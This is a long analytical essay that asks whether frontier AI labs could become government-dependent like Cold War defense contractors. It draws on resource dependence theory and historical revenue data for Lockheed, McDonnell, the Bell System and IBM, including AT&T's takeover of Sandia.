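# Frontier AI Labs' Commercial Revenue and the Comparison with Cold War Defense Dependence

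## The comparison and what dependence means

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. No government owns them, and most of their income comes from businesses and individuals who pay to use the models. Military and intelligence agencies want the same models, and writers on AI policy disagree about how much control the United States government could gain over the labs without buying or seizing them. The usual term for this is soft nationalization, in which a government gains increasing control over private companies through contracts, rules and permissions rather than ownership.

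People often compare frontier AI labs to Cold War defense companies. Those companies stayed in private hands, but many earned most of their income from the federal government, and a company with one dominant customer has strong reasons to do what that customer asks. If frontier labs are becoming similarly dependent, officials could shape which models the labs release, and who may use them for what, largely through purchasing and without a new AI law. Otherwise, officials would need another means of influence or would have to leave those decisions to the companies.

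### Who makes the comparison and who doubts it

Dubach's argument in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* is mainly financial. Lockheed started out building civilian aircraft and now earns 92.5% of its revenue from government contracts, a change he says took about fifty years. He expects the labs to change faster. They spend billions of dollars more than they earn, and defense contracts offer income that lasts for years and does not vanish when a competitor releases a better model. Classified work also requires separate staff hiring, buildings and security, which rivals cannot copy quickly. Once a product is inside classified systems, he adds, the cost of switching to another becomes close to prohibitive. A buyer who cannot easily switch also depends on its supplier. Dubach says he is more confident about the direction of the change than its timing.

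The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* makes a similar forecast on other grounds. It describes an escalation that begins with visibility (reporting duties, model evaluations), moves to conditional permission for training runs and releases, and ends in operational integration, with classified development and government priority over computing hardware. The likely result is a regime resembling the defense industry, with private owners and "public dependence". Sales to the government are only one part of that dependence, because the labs also need official help with chips, electricity, permits and access to foreign markets. An objection based on revenue therefore weakens Dubach's version of the comparison more than this one.

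jhallard, a sceptic who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier AI lab, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a government that coerced a lab could end up controlling one that had fallen behind. A government that redirects a steel mill's output still gets steel because the recipe is known, but a frontier lab has no settled recipe. Its position depends on a small number of researchers, many of them already rich, who can leave at will, and on how quickly they turn one model into the next. Coercion would drive some of them out and slow the rest. On this view, money is usually the fastest way to influence a lab but rarely the most powerful, because cash is not what the labs most lack. jhallard concedes that this could change substantially if the labs automate their own research. A company that now depends on 200 irreplaceable people might then come to depend on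 15 executives, which would make it much more like a defense contractor.

*Sooner or Later, Anthropic is Likely to Fall in Line* (2026), a think-tank post from the Takshashila Institution, contrasts the present with the Cold War. The state and the military then produced innovations and passed them to industry, whereas private labs now lead and try to set the terms of military use. As its title shows, the post does not conclude from this that the labs will hold out. The Next Web, a technology news site, found that losing Pentagon work in 2026 had so far barely affected Anthropic commercially.

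### The argument in four premises

Set out in order, the sceptical argument runs as follows.

1. Income from the government made Cold War defense firms controllable.
2. Frontier labs get little of their income from the government.
3. A firm with little government income can refuse what the government asks.
4. Nothing else the government holds can do the work that money did.

So the comparison between frontier labs and Cold War defense firms is weak.

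Few people dispute that the labs get little of their income from the government. Dubach's chart puts the government's share of revenue at 5% for OpenAI and 2% for Anthropic, though he gives no source for either figure. It is less clear that such a firm can refuse the government, because that claim could mean two things. It could mean that the firm would survive losing its government contracts, which The Next Web's report supports, at least in the short run. It could also mean that the firm would survive whatever the government did in response. The evidence from lost contracts is not enough to support this wider claim, and anyone who makes it is assuming that money is the government's only leverage.

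Schneier and Sanders (2026) move from the narrow reading to the wide one in *Anthropic and the Pentagon*. They write that the dispute between the company and the Pentagon was, on the surface, ordinary procurement, in which a buyer states its requirements and companies decide whether to meet them and at what price. But the government threatened more than the loss of contracts. It used a supply-chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and raised the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that lets the president put national defense orders first and allocate materials. jhallard, though sceptical about results, counts six kinds of lever: money, physical capital such as chips and power, digital capital such as data and model weights, control over a company's governance, the supply of talent (through visas and clearances), and regulation. So a sceptic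 can accept the first two premises, reject the fourth, and still doubt that control would be worth having.

### Dependence

Most later work on the subject starts from a definition in sociology. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of treating power as something a person or group simply has. Someone may dominate one neighbour and defer to another, so a statement about power is empty until it specifies over whom. He located power in the relation between two actors and derived it from dependence. The dependence of actor A on actor B, which he wrote D<sub>ab</sub>, rises with A's investment in goals that B can help or hinder, and falls as those goals become easier to reach outside the relation. Any estimate has to include the cost of the alternatives, since an alternative that would bankrupt A is hardly one at all. The power of B over A is the amount of resistance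 on A's part that B could overcome, and Emerson set the two equal:

P<sub>ba</sub> = D<sub>ab</sub> and P<sub>ab</sub> = D<sub>ba</sub>

B's power advantage is then P<sub>ba</sub> − P<sub>ab</sub>. The two quantities don't have a fixed total, so both can be large. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) gives the example of General Motors and Fisher Body, which each had a great deal of power over the other because General Motors could not easily get car bodies in volume from anyone else and Fisher Body had no other buyer of comparable size.

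Emerson gave only the direction in which investment and availability each affect dependence, and left the exact function combining them to observation. His theory therefore sets no threshold, such as 10% or 50% of sales, above which a firm counts as dependent.

Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, carried the idea over to companies and agencies. As Jaquette, in *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, sums up their account, one organization's dependence on another turns on three things:

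- The importance of the resource. This has two parts: relative magnitude, meaning the proportion of the organization's total inputs or outputs that the exchange makes up, and criticality, meaning whether the organization could keep going without it.
- The other party's discretion over the resource. Every business needs electricity, but a power company cannot simply refuse to sell it, so the need gives the power company little control.
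- The alternatives. Dependence grows as other sources become fewer.

The resource can be money, but Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, also list physical resources, information and social legitimacy. They add that legitimacy matters mainly when the party that confers it also controls material resources or valued information.

The government share is government payments or orders as a percentage of a company's total sales in the same year. It does not measure how badly the company needs what the government provides, how much control the government has over it, or whether the company could get it elsewhere. A government agency can therefore have more power over a company that gets 5% of its sales from the agency than over one that gets 50%. Suppose a company sells $200 million of aircraft instruments a year, $10 million of them to a government aviation agency. The agency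 also runs the only laboratory that certifies such instruments, and airlines will not buy them without a certificate. If the agency turned hostile, the company could lose all $200 million in sales. A second company sells $200 million of standard steel bolts a year, half of them to the same agency. Builders would buy that half at a price 2% lower, so losing the agency's business would cost the company $2 million a year.

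Small changes reverse the result. If the law required the laboratory to certify every instrument that passed a published test, the agency would lose its discretion, and the instrument maker would no longer be dependent, even with its 5% unchanged. If the agency ordered bolts to a pattern that nobody else used, the bolt maker could not sell half its output to anyone else, and would become dependent.

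The share of a firm's sales that goes to the government is still worth measuring. Pfeffer and Salancik reported two studies in which a higher share went together with compliance. Israeli managers whose firms sold proportionally more to the government said they would give up more of their return to invest in a development area the government had created. American defense contractors that depended more on the government replied more positively to women who asked about jobs, at a time when the government was pressing employers on affirmative action. These results directly support the premise that income made defense firms controllable, but both are correlations, one relies on what managers said they would do, and neither involved a demand that threatened a company's core business. Davis and Cobb complain that much of the evidence in Pfeffer and Salancik's book compares whole industries and may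 not hold for single firms, but this applies to the book's work on mergers and shared directors, not to these two studies.

Dependence also changes over time, because the weaker party works to reduce it. Emerson listed four ways to restore the balance: the weaker party can want less of what the stronger one offers, find it elsewhere, make the stronger party value the relationship more, or close off the stronger party's other options, typically by forming a coalition. A lab with millions of paying customers has found its income elsewhere. A coalition of labs would close off the Pentagon's options, but Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) described three other leading labs negotiating terms with the department while it threatened Anthropic.

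### What dependence is not

Dependence creates only the potential for influence, which is a change in what a company actually does. Emerson noted that power becomes visible only when one side makes a demand that the other would rather resist. A long period without conflict between a government and its contractors may therefore mean that the contractors always gave way, or that nobody asked them for anything they minded. Dependence also doesn't guarantee obedience, because companies answer to several groups at once, as Wry and colleagues stress. A lab that gave the Pentagon what it wanted might lose researchers or customers it needed more. Influence can also arise without much dependence, through persuasion or shared beliefs about a foreign rival. Some signs are ambiguous. Dubach reads the appointment of a former director of the National Security Agency to OpenAI's board as a step toward the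 defense industry, but in Pfeffer and Salancik's theory a company may appoint such a person to manage a dependence it already has.

Legal compulsion works even on a company that sells nothing to the government. An agency can usually let a contract lapse for its own reasons, but an order to produce something needs a statute behind it, and the company can challenge the order in court. Emerson thought his concept broad enough to cover most forms of power, and one could stretch it to cover compulsion by treating freedom from prosecution as a good that the state supplies, but that would hide this practical difference.

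Ownership gives the state a shareholder's rights, such as a vote on board members. The state can hold those rights without being a customer. The Cairo Review points to the Trump administration's stake in the chipmaker Intel and the president's interest in similar stakes in the labs. Even full ownership would leave the state dependent on a lab's staff because, as jhallard observes, a new board can replace a chief executive but cannot make a researcher work eighty hours a week.

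### Counting the money

Government contracts and lab revenue are each reported in several ways, and a percentage calculated from them means little unless both figures are measured on the same basis. For example, if a hypothetical company is one year into a three-year government contract, dividing the contract's full value by that year's revenue can overstate the company's dependence on the government.

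| Term | Meaning | Invented contract, first year |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | The most the government may spend under the contract, which it need not spend | $300 million over three years |
| Obligation | Money the government has legally committed under the contract | $80 million |
| Booked revenue | Income the company records for work it has done | $60 million |
| Payment | Cash the government has handed over | $45 million |

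The government's share of revenue also depends on how the company's total sales are measured. A run rate scales recent revenue up to a full year. If monthly sales climb evenly from $400 million in January to $1.2 billion in December, the company books $9.6 billion for the year, but its December run rate is twelve times $1.2 billion, or $14.4 billion. The first year's government revenue is 0.6% of booked sales. Dividing the whole three-year ceiling by that one year's sales gives 3.1%, about five times as much, and dividing the first year's government revenue by the run rate gives 0.4%.

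These mismatches occur in practice. Dubach compares Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $14 billion in February 2026, which is a run rate, with OpenAI's $13.1 billion for the full year of 2025, which makes Anthropic look larger than a like-for-like comparison would. The Next Web later put Anthropic's run rate at about $30 billion, so a percentage calculated in February would have halved within months with no change in government spending. On the government's side, contract ceilings are especially risky to use because more than half of the Pentagon's contract dollars, by Dubach's figures, go through "indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity" contracts, which fix the terms in advance and leave the amounts to later orders. The Pentagon's main cloud-computing contract had produced over $3.9 billion in such orders within three years, but that total covers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle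 and doesn't show how much each received.

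## How much the Cold War defense primes drew from government

The sceptical argument starts from the claim that income from the government made Cold War defense firms controllable. In both the early 1960s and 1990, the big aircraft and missile builders made most of their sales to the federal government. It is harder to tell whether this income gave officials their control, because the government also owned much of the plant these companies used, paid for most of their research and wrote rules for their internal management.

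### Orders and sales

In *An Exploratory Analysis of Defense/Space Companies*, Weidenbaum (1965) examined the 35 companies with the largest orders from the Defense Department and NASA in fiscal 1962. He divided each company's orders by its total sales for its own financial year ending in 1962. Eight of the results are below.

| Company | Defense and NASA orders | Orders as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|
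| Republic Aviation | $340 million | 100% or more |
| McDonnell Aircraft | $379 million | 97% |
| Lockheed Aircraft | $1,425 million | 81% |
| North American Aviation | $1,232 million | 75% |
| Boeing | $1,148 million | 65% |
| General Dynamics | $1,225 million | 65% |
| General Electric | $999 million | 21% |
| General Motors | $450 million | 3% |

Defense orders equaled more than 50% of sales at about half of the 35 companies, most of them in aerospace. The shares were lowest at large manufacturers with other markets, such as IBM at 9% and American Telephone and Telegraph at 4%. Ranking the companies by dollars would hide this difference. General Motors took more in defense orders than McDonnell, but they were a small part of its $14.6 billion in sales, while McDonnell had hardly any other business.

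A single order often covers several years of work, so a company that wins a large contract in a year of low sales can have orders above its total sales for that year. This is how Republic's ratio reached 100% or more. The order and sales figures also cover slightly different months, because the government's fiscal year then ran from July to June and many companies used a different one.

Some orders never become sales. The Department of Defense's *100 Companies*, which listed the largest contractors for fiscal 1959, counted new orders minus cancellations and left out any part of an open-ended contract that officials had not yet turned into a specific order. Its figures are therefore closer to obligations than to contract ceilings. North American's total of $1,018 million still included awards for the F-108 fighter, which the government cancelled after the fiscal year ended, and for the B-70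 bomber, which it then cut back sharply.

Subcontracts distort the ratio in another way. Contractors that reported on subcontracting in 1959 passed 49.6% of their military receipts to their direct subcontractors. A firm that makes wings for another firm's bomber is paid with government money, but that money is counted as the other firm's order. Weidenbaum warned that his ratios might be inaccurate for this reason. He put Northrop, a military aircraft maker, at 44%, but it may have depended on defense more than that.

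The data for the 1950s are even rougher. *Economics of Defense Procurement and Small Business*, by Novick and Springer, lists 25 companies with a large military business, with each company's military contracts from July 1950 to December 1955 and its annual sales from 1950 to 1957. Dividing contracts by sales does not give the government's share of a company's sales. Boeing's contracts came to $5.96 billion, but its sales for all of 1950 through 1955 were only about $4.2 billion, so a good part of the contract money was for work it had not yet delivered. Contracts also exceeded sales at Lockheed, Douglas, North American and McDonnell, but were less than half of sales at Sperry-Rand. These figures are consistent with heavy dependence on government among the aircraft builders.

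This income was unstable. Republic's sales rose from $58 million in 1950 to $547 million in 1955, then fell to $269 million in 1957. Novick and Springer, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, blamed contractors' "feast-or-famine condition" on the budget process, in which Congress and the president released huge sums in a crisis such as the Korean War and cut them back afterwards.

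### 1990 and the present

By the end of the Cold War, orders could mislead in the opposite direction. In *Defense Companies*, the Office of Technology Assessment (1992), which did research for Congress, compared the largest contractors' 1990 sales with their Defense Department awards. It also charted the share of each company's sales that went to the federal government as a whole.

| Company | 1990 sales | Defense Department awards | Awards as a share of sales | Reliance on government |
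|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Dynamics | $10.2 billion | $6.3 billion | 62% | Government over half of sales |
| McDonnell Douglas | $16.2 billion | $8.2 billion | 51% | Government over half of sales |
| Lockheed | $9.9 billion | $3.6 billion | 36% | Government over half of sales |
| Rockwell International | $12.4 billion | $2.2 billion | 18% | Government over half of sales |
| General Electric | $58.4 billion | $5.6 billion | 10% | Government about a sixth of sales |
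| Boeing | $27.6 billion | $2.3 billion | 8% | Defense under a third of business |

Lockheed drew more than half of its income from the government in 1990, although its Pentagon awards suggest little more than a third. The awards understate the share because Lockheed's sales that year included work under contracts from earlier years, when budgets were larger, and because it also sold to other agencies. The error can be large. Rockwell was NASA's biggest contractor, so a count of Pentagon awards misses much of what it sold to the government.

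Boeing had changed the most since 1962. It still built military aircraft, but its airliner sales had grown until defense made up less than a third of its business. Boeing's history shows that a high government share need not be permanent, although few contractors had a civilian product so close to their military one.

The category "defense prime" also covers a wider range of companies than people usually assume when they compare the primes with frontier labs. Platt (1993), in *Defense Drawdown*, a paper for the Defense Conversion Commission, found that defense made up an average of only 25% of revenue among the top prime contractors in 1991, ranging from 5.1% at the telephone company GTE to 100% at the munitions maker Alliant Techsystems. The claim that Cold War contractors depended on government money is true of Lockheed and McDonnell but not of General Electric, which had larger defense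 orders than McDonnell in 1962.

Lockheed Martin, today's largest prime, depends on government much as its predecessors did. Its 2025 annual report, *Form 10-K*, lists sales of $75.0 billion, with 72% from the United States government and 63% from the Defense Department alone. The other 28% came from foreign customers, but about 77% of those foreign sales also passed through the American government, which signs the contract and arranges the sale. Adding them brings the share paid by or through the American government to roughly 94%. Dubach's figure of 92.5% for Lockheed is close to this broader share and well above the 72% that came from the government as a customer.

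Other primes depend less on the American government. FactSet's *How Much Do Government Contracts Contribute to Defense Suppliers’ Revenue Share* (2022), a post by an outside contributor, cites 2021 annual reports in which the government accounted for 49% of Boeing's revenue and 48% of Raytheon's. Boeing's share is higher than in 1990, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 1990 figure covers defense business and the 2021 figure covers all American government contracts.

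### Factories and research

These companies got more than income from the government. To see what else they got, Weidenbaum compared six aerospace firms (Lockheed, McDonnell, North American, Boeing, Douglas and United Aircraft) with six companies that sold mainly to private customers (American Can, International Harvester, Johns-Manville, National Dairy Products, National Steel and Union Carbide). He chose the second group by taking the companies next to the aerospace firms in *Fortune* magazine's ranking of manufacturers by sales. Each group sold about $7.5 billion of goods in 1962.

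The aerospace firms owned plant and equipment worth 7% of their sales (a little over $500 million), compared with 26% (almost $2 billion) for the commercial firms. Weidenbaum took the gap as indirect evidence of how much capital the government supplied, since the defense establishment provided its contractors with large amounts of manufacturing and research plant. Some of the gap must come from his choice of companies, because making steel or chemicals takes a lot of equipment whoever the customer is.

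The arrangement suited shareholders. Aerospace profits were lower as a share of sales, at 2.2% against 5.2%, but higher as a return on shareholders' investment, at 13.8% against 9.2%, because shareholders had put up little of the capital. A company that gave up government work would have had to buy or rent its own factories, spreading the same profit over a much larger investment.

Defense contractors still use government-owned plants. In 2025 the government owned 17.0 million of the 66.5 million square feet of floor space that Lockheed Martin used. In the company's aircraft division, which makes the F-35 fighter, the government owned 14.7 million of 22.6 million square feet, or about 65%.

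Research depended even more on government money. Weidenbaum estimated that research and development came to 22.5% of sales at the aerospace firms and 4.3% at the commercial ones, and that the government paid for about 90% of the aerospace research. He based these estimates on National Science Foundation data for whole industries, so they may be wrong for any one of the six.

Company-level figures from the 1950s show the same pattern. Novick and Springer put North American's military research contracts for fiscal 1954 to 1956 at $421 million, nearly three times the company's 1956 net worth of $153 million. Aerojet General had $115 million in such contracts and a net worth of $16 million. Companies of this size could not have paid for the work themselves. They earned their main profit only if the military went on to order the finished weapon in quantity, so a company that had spent years on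 a design still depended on a second decision by the same buyer.

The government also supplied much of the cash that contractors needed while work was under way. Platt describes a system of progress payments that let a large contractor collect 85% of its costs as it incurred them, before it delivered anything. A company that borrowed privately instead could not charge the interest to its government contracts. Private lenders were also wary. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, rated the bonds of Weidenbaum's aerospace group lower-medium or speculative, and those of the commercial group at least a step higher.

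### The customer as manager

The Pentagon set conditions on how its suppliers ran themselves, as well as the conditions buyers often set on what they buy. The Armed Services Procurement Regulation, the rulebook for military contracts, covered contractors' financial reporting, planning methods, overtime, foreign purchases, patents and pay rates, and restricted what they could give to charity. Through a process called renegotiation, the government could also decide after the work was finished how much profit a company could keep.

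The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, once objected that a defense contractor was leasing computers when it would have been cheaper for the government to buy them and lend them to the company. The contractor answered that leasing made sense because computers went out of date so fast. The auditors replied that the government should have the right to manage the equipment because it was bearing most of the cost. Weidenbaum noticed that neither side had appealed to management prerogative, a company's ordinary freedom to choose its own equipment.

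He concluded that defense and space work was becoming an unusual kind of regulated industry, one that might at times fairly be called "semi-nationalized." An electricity company argues its case before an independent commission, whereas a defense contractor was regulated by its own customer through clauses in the contract. Almost thirty years later, Platt described the same arrangement in weapons work, writing that the Pentagon chose what the companies made, influenced where their capital came from and supervised their internal operations.

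The companies still made some decisions themselves. General Dynamics depended on the government for more than half of its sales, yet it planned to raise its dividends while cutting tens of thousands of jobs after 1987. In 1991 it awarded about 25 top executives bonuses tied to its share price and worth roughly three times their annual base pay, to be paid out in later years. The company was free to adopt this plan, though its board replaced it with a more conventional one that November.

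Officials are now also trying to influence how contractors pay shareholders and executives. On January 7, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on contractors that underperform. According to *President Trump Issues Executive Order Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the order applies to companies that invest too little of their own capital in production, give government work too low a priority or produce too slowly. It seeks to stop them from buying back shares or paying dividends until they fix the problem, and it requires future contracts to tie executive pay to performance.

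Another law firm's note, Akin's *New Executive Order Requires Limits on Stock Buy-Backs, Dividends and Executive Compensation*, says that recent court decisions require such directives to rest on a specific statute, which may limit how the government carries out the order. Lockheed Martin told investors that it expected the restrictions to arrive during 2026 as a new clause in defense contracts, so they would apply only to companies that sign such contracts.

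### Why the companies stayed

A contractor that disliked these terms had few alternatives, because no private customer wanted a ballistic missile or a nuclear submarine. Platt listed further barriers to leaving: the government owned the research, the equipment was too specialized for other uses, the workforce had narrow skills, and the heavy overheads of defense work made civilian prices hard to match.

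Even in aircraft, where military and commercial products are most alike, the Office of Technology Assessment found that the main obstacle to commercial work was business practice rather than technology. Military customers wanted maximum performance, with cost secondary, while airlines wanted safety and low cost. Contractors had also developed costly expertise in the Pentagon's accounting and audit rules, which had no value to commercial buyers.

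Weidenbaum wrote that defense companies had had a "singular lack of success" in civilian markets. Even after the previous year's cutbacks, he found them waiting for a government agency to request proposals before spending much on new civilian products.

Many of the specialists therefore shrank when military spending fell after 1986. General Dynamics went from 105,400 employees in 1987 to 85,000 by the autumn of 1991, and planned to have 63,000 by the end of 1994. A single cancellation could do more damage to a smaller firm. When Fairchild-Republic lost the contract for the T-46 trainer in 1987, 3,000 people lost their jobs and the company stopped making airplanes.

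### Income as the cause

These facts make it likely that the aerospace firms would have found it very hard to defy the Pentagon, but they don't show that income was the reason. The companies with the highest government shares of sales also worked in government-owned plants, depended on government research contracts and made goods that nobody else would buy. Weidenbaum's comparison covers twelve companies in one year, and his two groups differ in all of these respects at once. If the government had kept buying from Lockheed but taken back the plants it owned, Lockheed's sales ratio would have been the same, but its position would have been much weaker.

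The procurement rules came with the contract, so a company that earned 3% of its sales from defense had to follow them on its defense work just as McDonnell did. The share of sales from defense mattered because it determined whether a company could afford to turn the contract down. Novick and Springer reported that some firms with other uses for their staff and factories refused further military work, saying "never again" after one or two rounds of it.

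Their remark also suggests that a high government share of revenue may have been partly a result of a company's weakness, as well as a cause of it. If companies with alternatives tended to leave, those that remained would be both dependent and compliant because they had nowhere else to sell.

None of these studies records what happened when a company resisted an official's demand. Weidenbaum had ratios and a general impression of passivity, and he said only that the differences he had measured "may be indicative" of deeper changes. The evidence therefore supports a weaker form of the first premise, that government income helped make the specialized aerospace firms controllable in combination with several other things the government supplied. The frontier labs lack that income, so the comparison depends on how much the other things contributed, and the Cold War accounts cannot separate their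 effects from the effect of income.

### The bargaining power they kept

The government also depended on the contractors. The United States no longer had a well-developed system of arsenals to design and build weapons, so the contractors held much of the country's engineering capacity. Weidenbaum thought their position was strongest once a project was under way. The company that had done most of the work on a weapon could usually finish it better and more cheaply than a newcomer, and it knew more about the technical details than the officials who negotiated contract changes. Novick and Springer saw the same effect at an earlier stage, since few if any suppliers could deliver a finished weapon on schedule unless they had taken part in the research behind it.

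Contractors could also assign their best lawyers, accountants, negotiators and engineers to the matters most important to them. Weidenbaum suspected that the public had a distorted view of the results because the press reported on contractors that got too good a bargain but not on those that got a bad one.

Two submarine contractors used this power when the Navy planned in 1991 to cut its purchases of the Seawolf attack submarine from three a year to one. General Dynamics threatened to close its Electric Boat submarine yard in Connecticut unless it received all the Seawolf contracts. Tenneco, which owned the rival yard at Newport News in Virginia, said it would halve its workforce there and leave the submarine business unless it received half of them. The Navy could not satisfy both, and if either company carried out its threat, only one of the two would be left to build the Navy's submarines.

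## The Bell System and IBM: large defense work at companies with other income

The Bell System and IBM did a great deal of defense work but earned most of their money from civilian customers, as the frontier labs do today. This makes them a better test of the effect of income than the aircraft builders, which depended on the government for so many things at once that the effect of income can't be isolated. The Bell System, which provided most of the country's telephone service, consisted of American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), its manufacturer Western Electric, its research arm Bell Labs and its local telephone companies. IBM sold office machines and, from the 1950s, computers.

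Neither company needed government contracts to survive. The Bell System still agreed in 1949 to run a nuclear weapons laboratory for no profit, while the Justice Department was suing to break it up. It was freer to leave defense work than Lockheed or McDonnell, but when it decided in 1970 to get out of missile defense, it planned to finish the current phase first.

### A small share of a very large company

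In fiscal 1962 the Bell System received $478.5 million in defense and space orders, more than all but seven of the 35 contractors that Weidenbaum examined. These orders, which exclude subcontracts, equaled 4.1% of the company's $11.7 billion in sales that year.

The 4.1% describes the whole group, but the defense work was concentrated in Western Electric and Bell Labs. Western Electric signed the contracts and made the equipment, and Bell Labs did the research and development. In a survey of the company for its new managers, Western Electric (1964) named two major goals, improving communications for the Bell System and helping the government with defense and space. Whippany, one of Bell Labs' four main sites in New York and New Jersey, was its center for military work. Projects there and elsewhere included the Nike missile systems, radio guidance and underwater sound.

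The military share of Bell Labs' own budget was almost certainly much higher than 4%, but the Bell System described it vaguely in public. In an undated advertisement, *These 3 Vital Steps bring you the world's best telephone service*, it said that most of the Labs' research was in communications, "but much of it devoted to defense." This wording suggests that the defense share was below half, but doesn't show how far below.

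*Memories* (Noll, 2015), a history by a former Bell Labs engineer, puts the Bell System's spending on research and development at about 2.8% of its revenue in the mid-1960s. Applied to the 1962 sales figure, this gives a rough estimate of $330 million. It is unclear how much of the $478.5 million in orders paid for work at the Labs rather than at factories and subcontractors, and whether the 2.8% includes government-funded research. The table shows how much these two unknowns matter.

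| Assumed part of the 1962 orders spent at Bell Labs | Military share of the Labs' budget if the $330 million includes this work | Military share if this work comes on top |
|---|---|---|
| 10% ($48 million) | 15% | 13% |
| 25% ($120 million) | 36% | 27% |
| 40% ($191 million) | 58% | 37% |

If the advertisement described the same period, the 58% figure is unlikely. A share as low as 4% is also unlikely, because the Labs would then have done only about $14 million of military work in the year. Five years earlier, Nike-Zeus alone, a system for shooting down ballistic missiles, had a first-year budget of about $12 million, according to Bell Laboratories' *History of ABM Development*, although this included payments to subcontractors.

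The share must also have changed over time, so a percentage for one year of the Cold War is a poor guide to another. Nike-Zeus grew out of a study that began in 1955 with $1.65 million for 18 months. Safeguard, its eventual successor, needed several thousand people at its peak, according to Bell Laboratories' *Management and Overall Approach*. Some of them presumably worked at other companies. By comparison, the Labs had just over 14,000 employees in 1965.

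Even a high share of military work at Bell Labs did not make the Bell System dependent on military money. If the Labs had lost $120 million of military work in 1962, AT&T could have replaced all of that money with about 1% of the group's sales. It might not have wanted to, since a telephone company has little use for missile engineers, and some of them would probably have lost their jobs. But the parent company would have been in no danger, whereas Lockheed had no comparable source of money. When a frontier lab sets up a government division, there is the same choice between measuring government money as a share of the division's income or of the whole company's. The division may get all its income from the government while the company gets very little.

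IBM's figures differ even more. Air Force contracts brought in over half of its electronic data processing revenue in the 1950s, yet defense and space orders were 8.7% of its total sales in 1962 ($168.1 million out of $1,925.2 million). This doesn't show that IBM's dependence fell, because the first figure covers one customer in a single line of business, while the second covers all defense and space orders across the whole company. For example, if data processing had been a fifth of IBM's sales in some year of the 1950s, an Air Force share of just over half would have been about 10% of total sales.

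Most of the military money in data processing paid for IBM's research and development on SAGE, a computer network for air defense. SAGE was the company's largest project through the mid-1950s, and 7,000 to 8,000 IBM employees worked on it at the peak. If the Air Force had cancelled it, IBM would have kept its older office-machine business but lost the main support for its newest one. That sort of dependence may not show in a company's total sales, and it matters most when the new business is expected to replace the old.

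### Sandia

In May 1949 the government asked the Bell System to take over Sandia Laboratory in Albuquerque, New Mexico, which assembled atomic bombs and made parts for them. The University of California ran Sandia as a branch of Los Alamos, but its regents wanted to give Sandia up because they thought a university should not do weapons work in peacetime. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, wanted to replace the university with a company that could combine research, manufacturing and factory management. *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman, 1988) describes the negotiations using letters and memoranda from Sandia's archives.

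AT&T had the right combination in Bell Labs and Western Electric, and part of the government was trying to hire them together. But on January 14 of that year, the Justice Department had filed an antitrust suit to separate Western Electric from the rest of the Bell System.

The commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, asked President Truman to take a personal interest and gave him draft letters to choose from. On May 13 Truman wrote to the heads of AT&T and Bell Labs that they had "an opportunity to render an exceptional service in the national interest." Leroy Wilson, AT&T's president, was not eager, because the company already had heavy defense commitments. When Lilienthal visited him at home on May 30, Wilson raised the lawsuit and asked for assurance that taking the job would not be held against AT&T.

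A week later the commission's lawyers met Justice Department officials, who said they saw no antitrust reason to avoid hiring AT&T. The commission could go ahead, but the officials had promised nothing about the suit. Wilson then also asked that the record show that the government had approached AT&T, rather than the reverse, and that Truman know about his concerns.

Lilienthal saw President Truman and reported back to Wilson. According to Wilson's note of the conversation, Truman felt that the company should not worry about the problem. Wilson also wrote that Lilienthal had implied, but not stated, that the Justice Department had no program to press the suit and that the Bell System could carry on as it was. Wilson accepted the job on July 1.

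The terms show that money played little part in the arrangement. Wilson insisted on no profit and no fee, partly because the chemical company DuPont had been accused of profiting from war. General James McCormack, who directed the commission's weapons work, wanted to pay a fee so that the commission could make AT&T "pay for blunders." Fred Lack of Western Electric refused, arguing that a company working without a fee should be free to run the laboratory according to "good industrial practice," without detailed rules on costs. Refusing the fee also left the commission with one less way to discipline AT&T.

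The government carried nearly all the risk. It paid all of Sandia's costs except those caused by willful misconduct or bad faith by the officers in control. It also accepted liability for injuries and damage to outsiders, even where the contractor had been negligent. Western Electric's lawyer had pointed out that a normal limit on this protection might be far too small for the kind of disaster that could happen. The government owned the buildings and decided whether anyone could patent what Sandia's employees invented, although AT&T received a license to use the government's Sandia patents. Western Electric put $1,000 into Sandia Corporation, the subsidiary it created to run the laboratory, and the subsidiary invested the money in savings bonds.

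Some critics concluded that AT&T took the job mainly to improve its position in the lawsuit. Furman, who wrote for Sandia's own history project, disagrees. He points to the company's long record of public service and wartime work, and says it had little to gain "except governmental good will." But a company facing a breakup has an unusually strong reason to want that good will. The documents don't settle whether Wilson wanted only to keep the contract from hurting his case or hoped it would help.

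If AT&T hoped for a trade, it did not get one. It asked for the suit to be postponed and failed, although in practice the case did not move forward until 1951. The Atomic Energy Commission needed AT&T's help, but the Justice Department controlled the lawsuit and had not asked for anything. In Pfeffer and Salancik's terms, the commission lacked discretion over what AT&T most wanted. The suit may still have made AT&T more willing to help, since Wilson could not know how much a friendly commission would be able to do for the company.

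### The transistor and the antitrust suit

The government could also affect the Bell System's plans for products developed without government money. In late 1947, Bell Labs invented the transistor, the electronic switch and amplifier on which modern computers depend. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, reports that the Defense Department had not directly funded the work, but that the Labs' managers still feared the military would classify it and restrict its civilian uses. In June 1948 they gave senior military researchers a private demonstration, partly to find out whether the military would do so. The military did not ask for secrecy, but the managers' fear was reasonable.

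The antitrust suit had a more lasting effect. It made AT&T reluctant to start a business selling transistors while the Justice Department was challenging the businesses it already had. Mowery thinks the company may also have kept its prices for transistor parts and patent licenses low to avoid drawing attention to its market power. If so, the government influenced AT&T's commercial decisions without making any demand.

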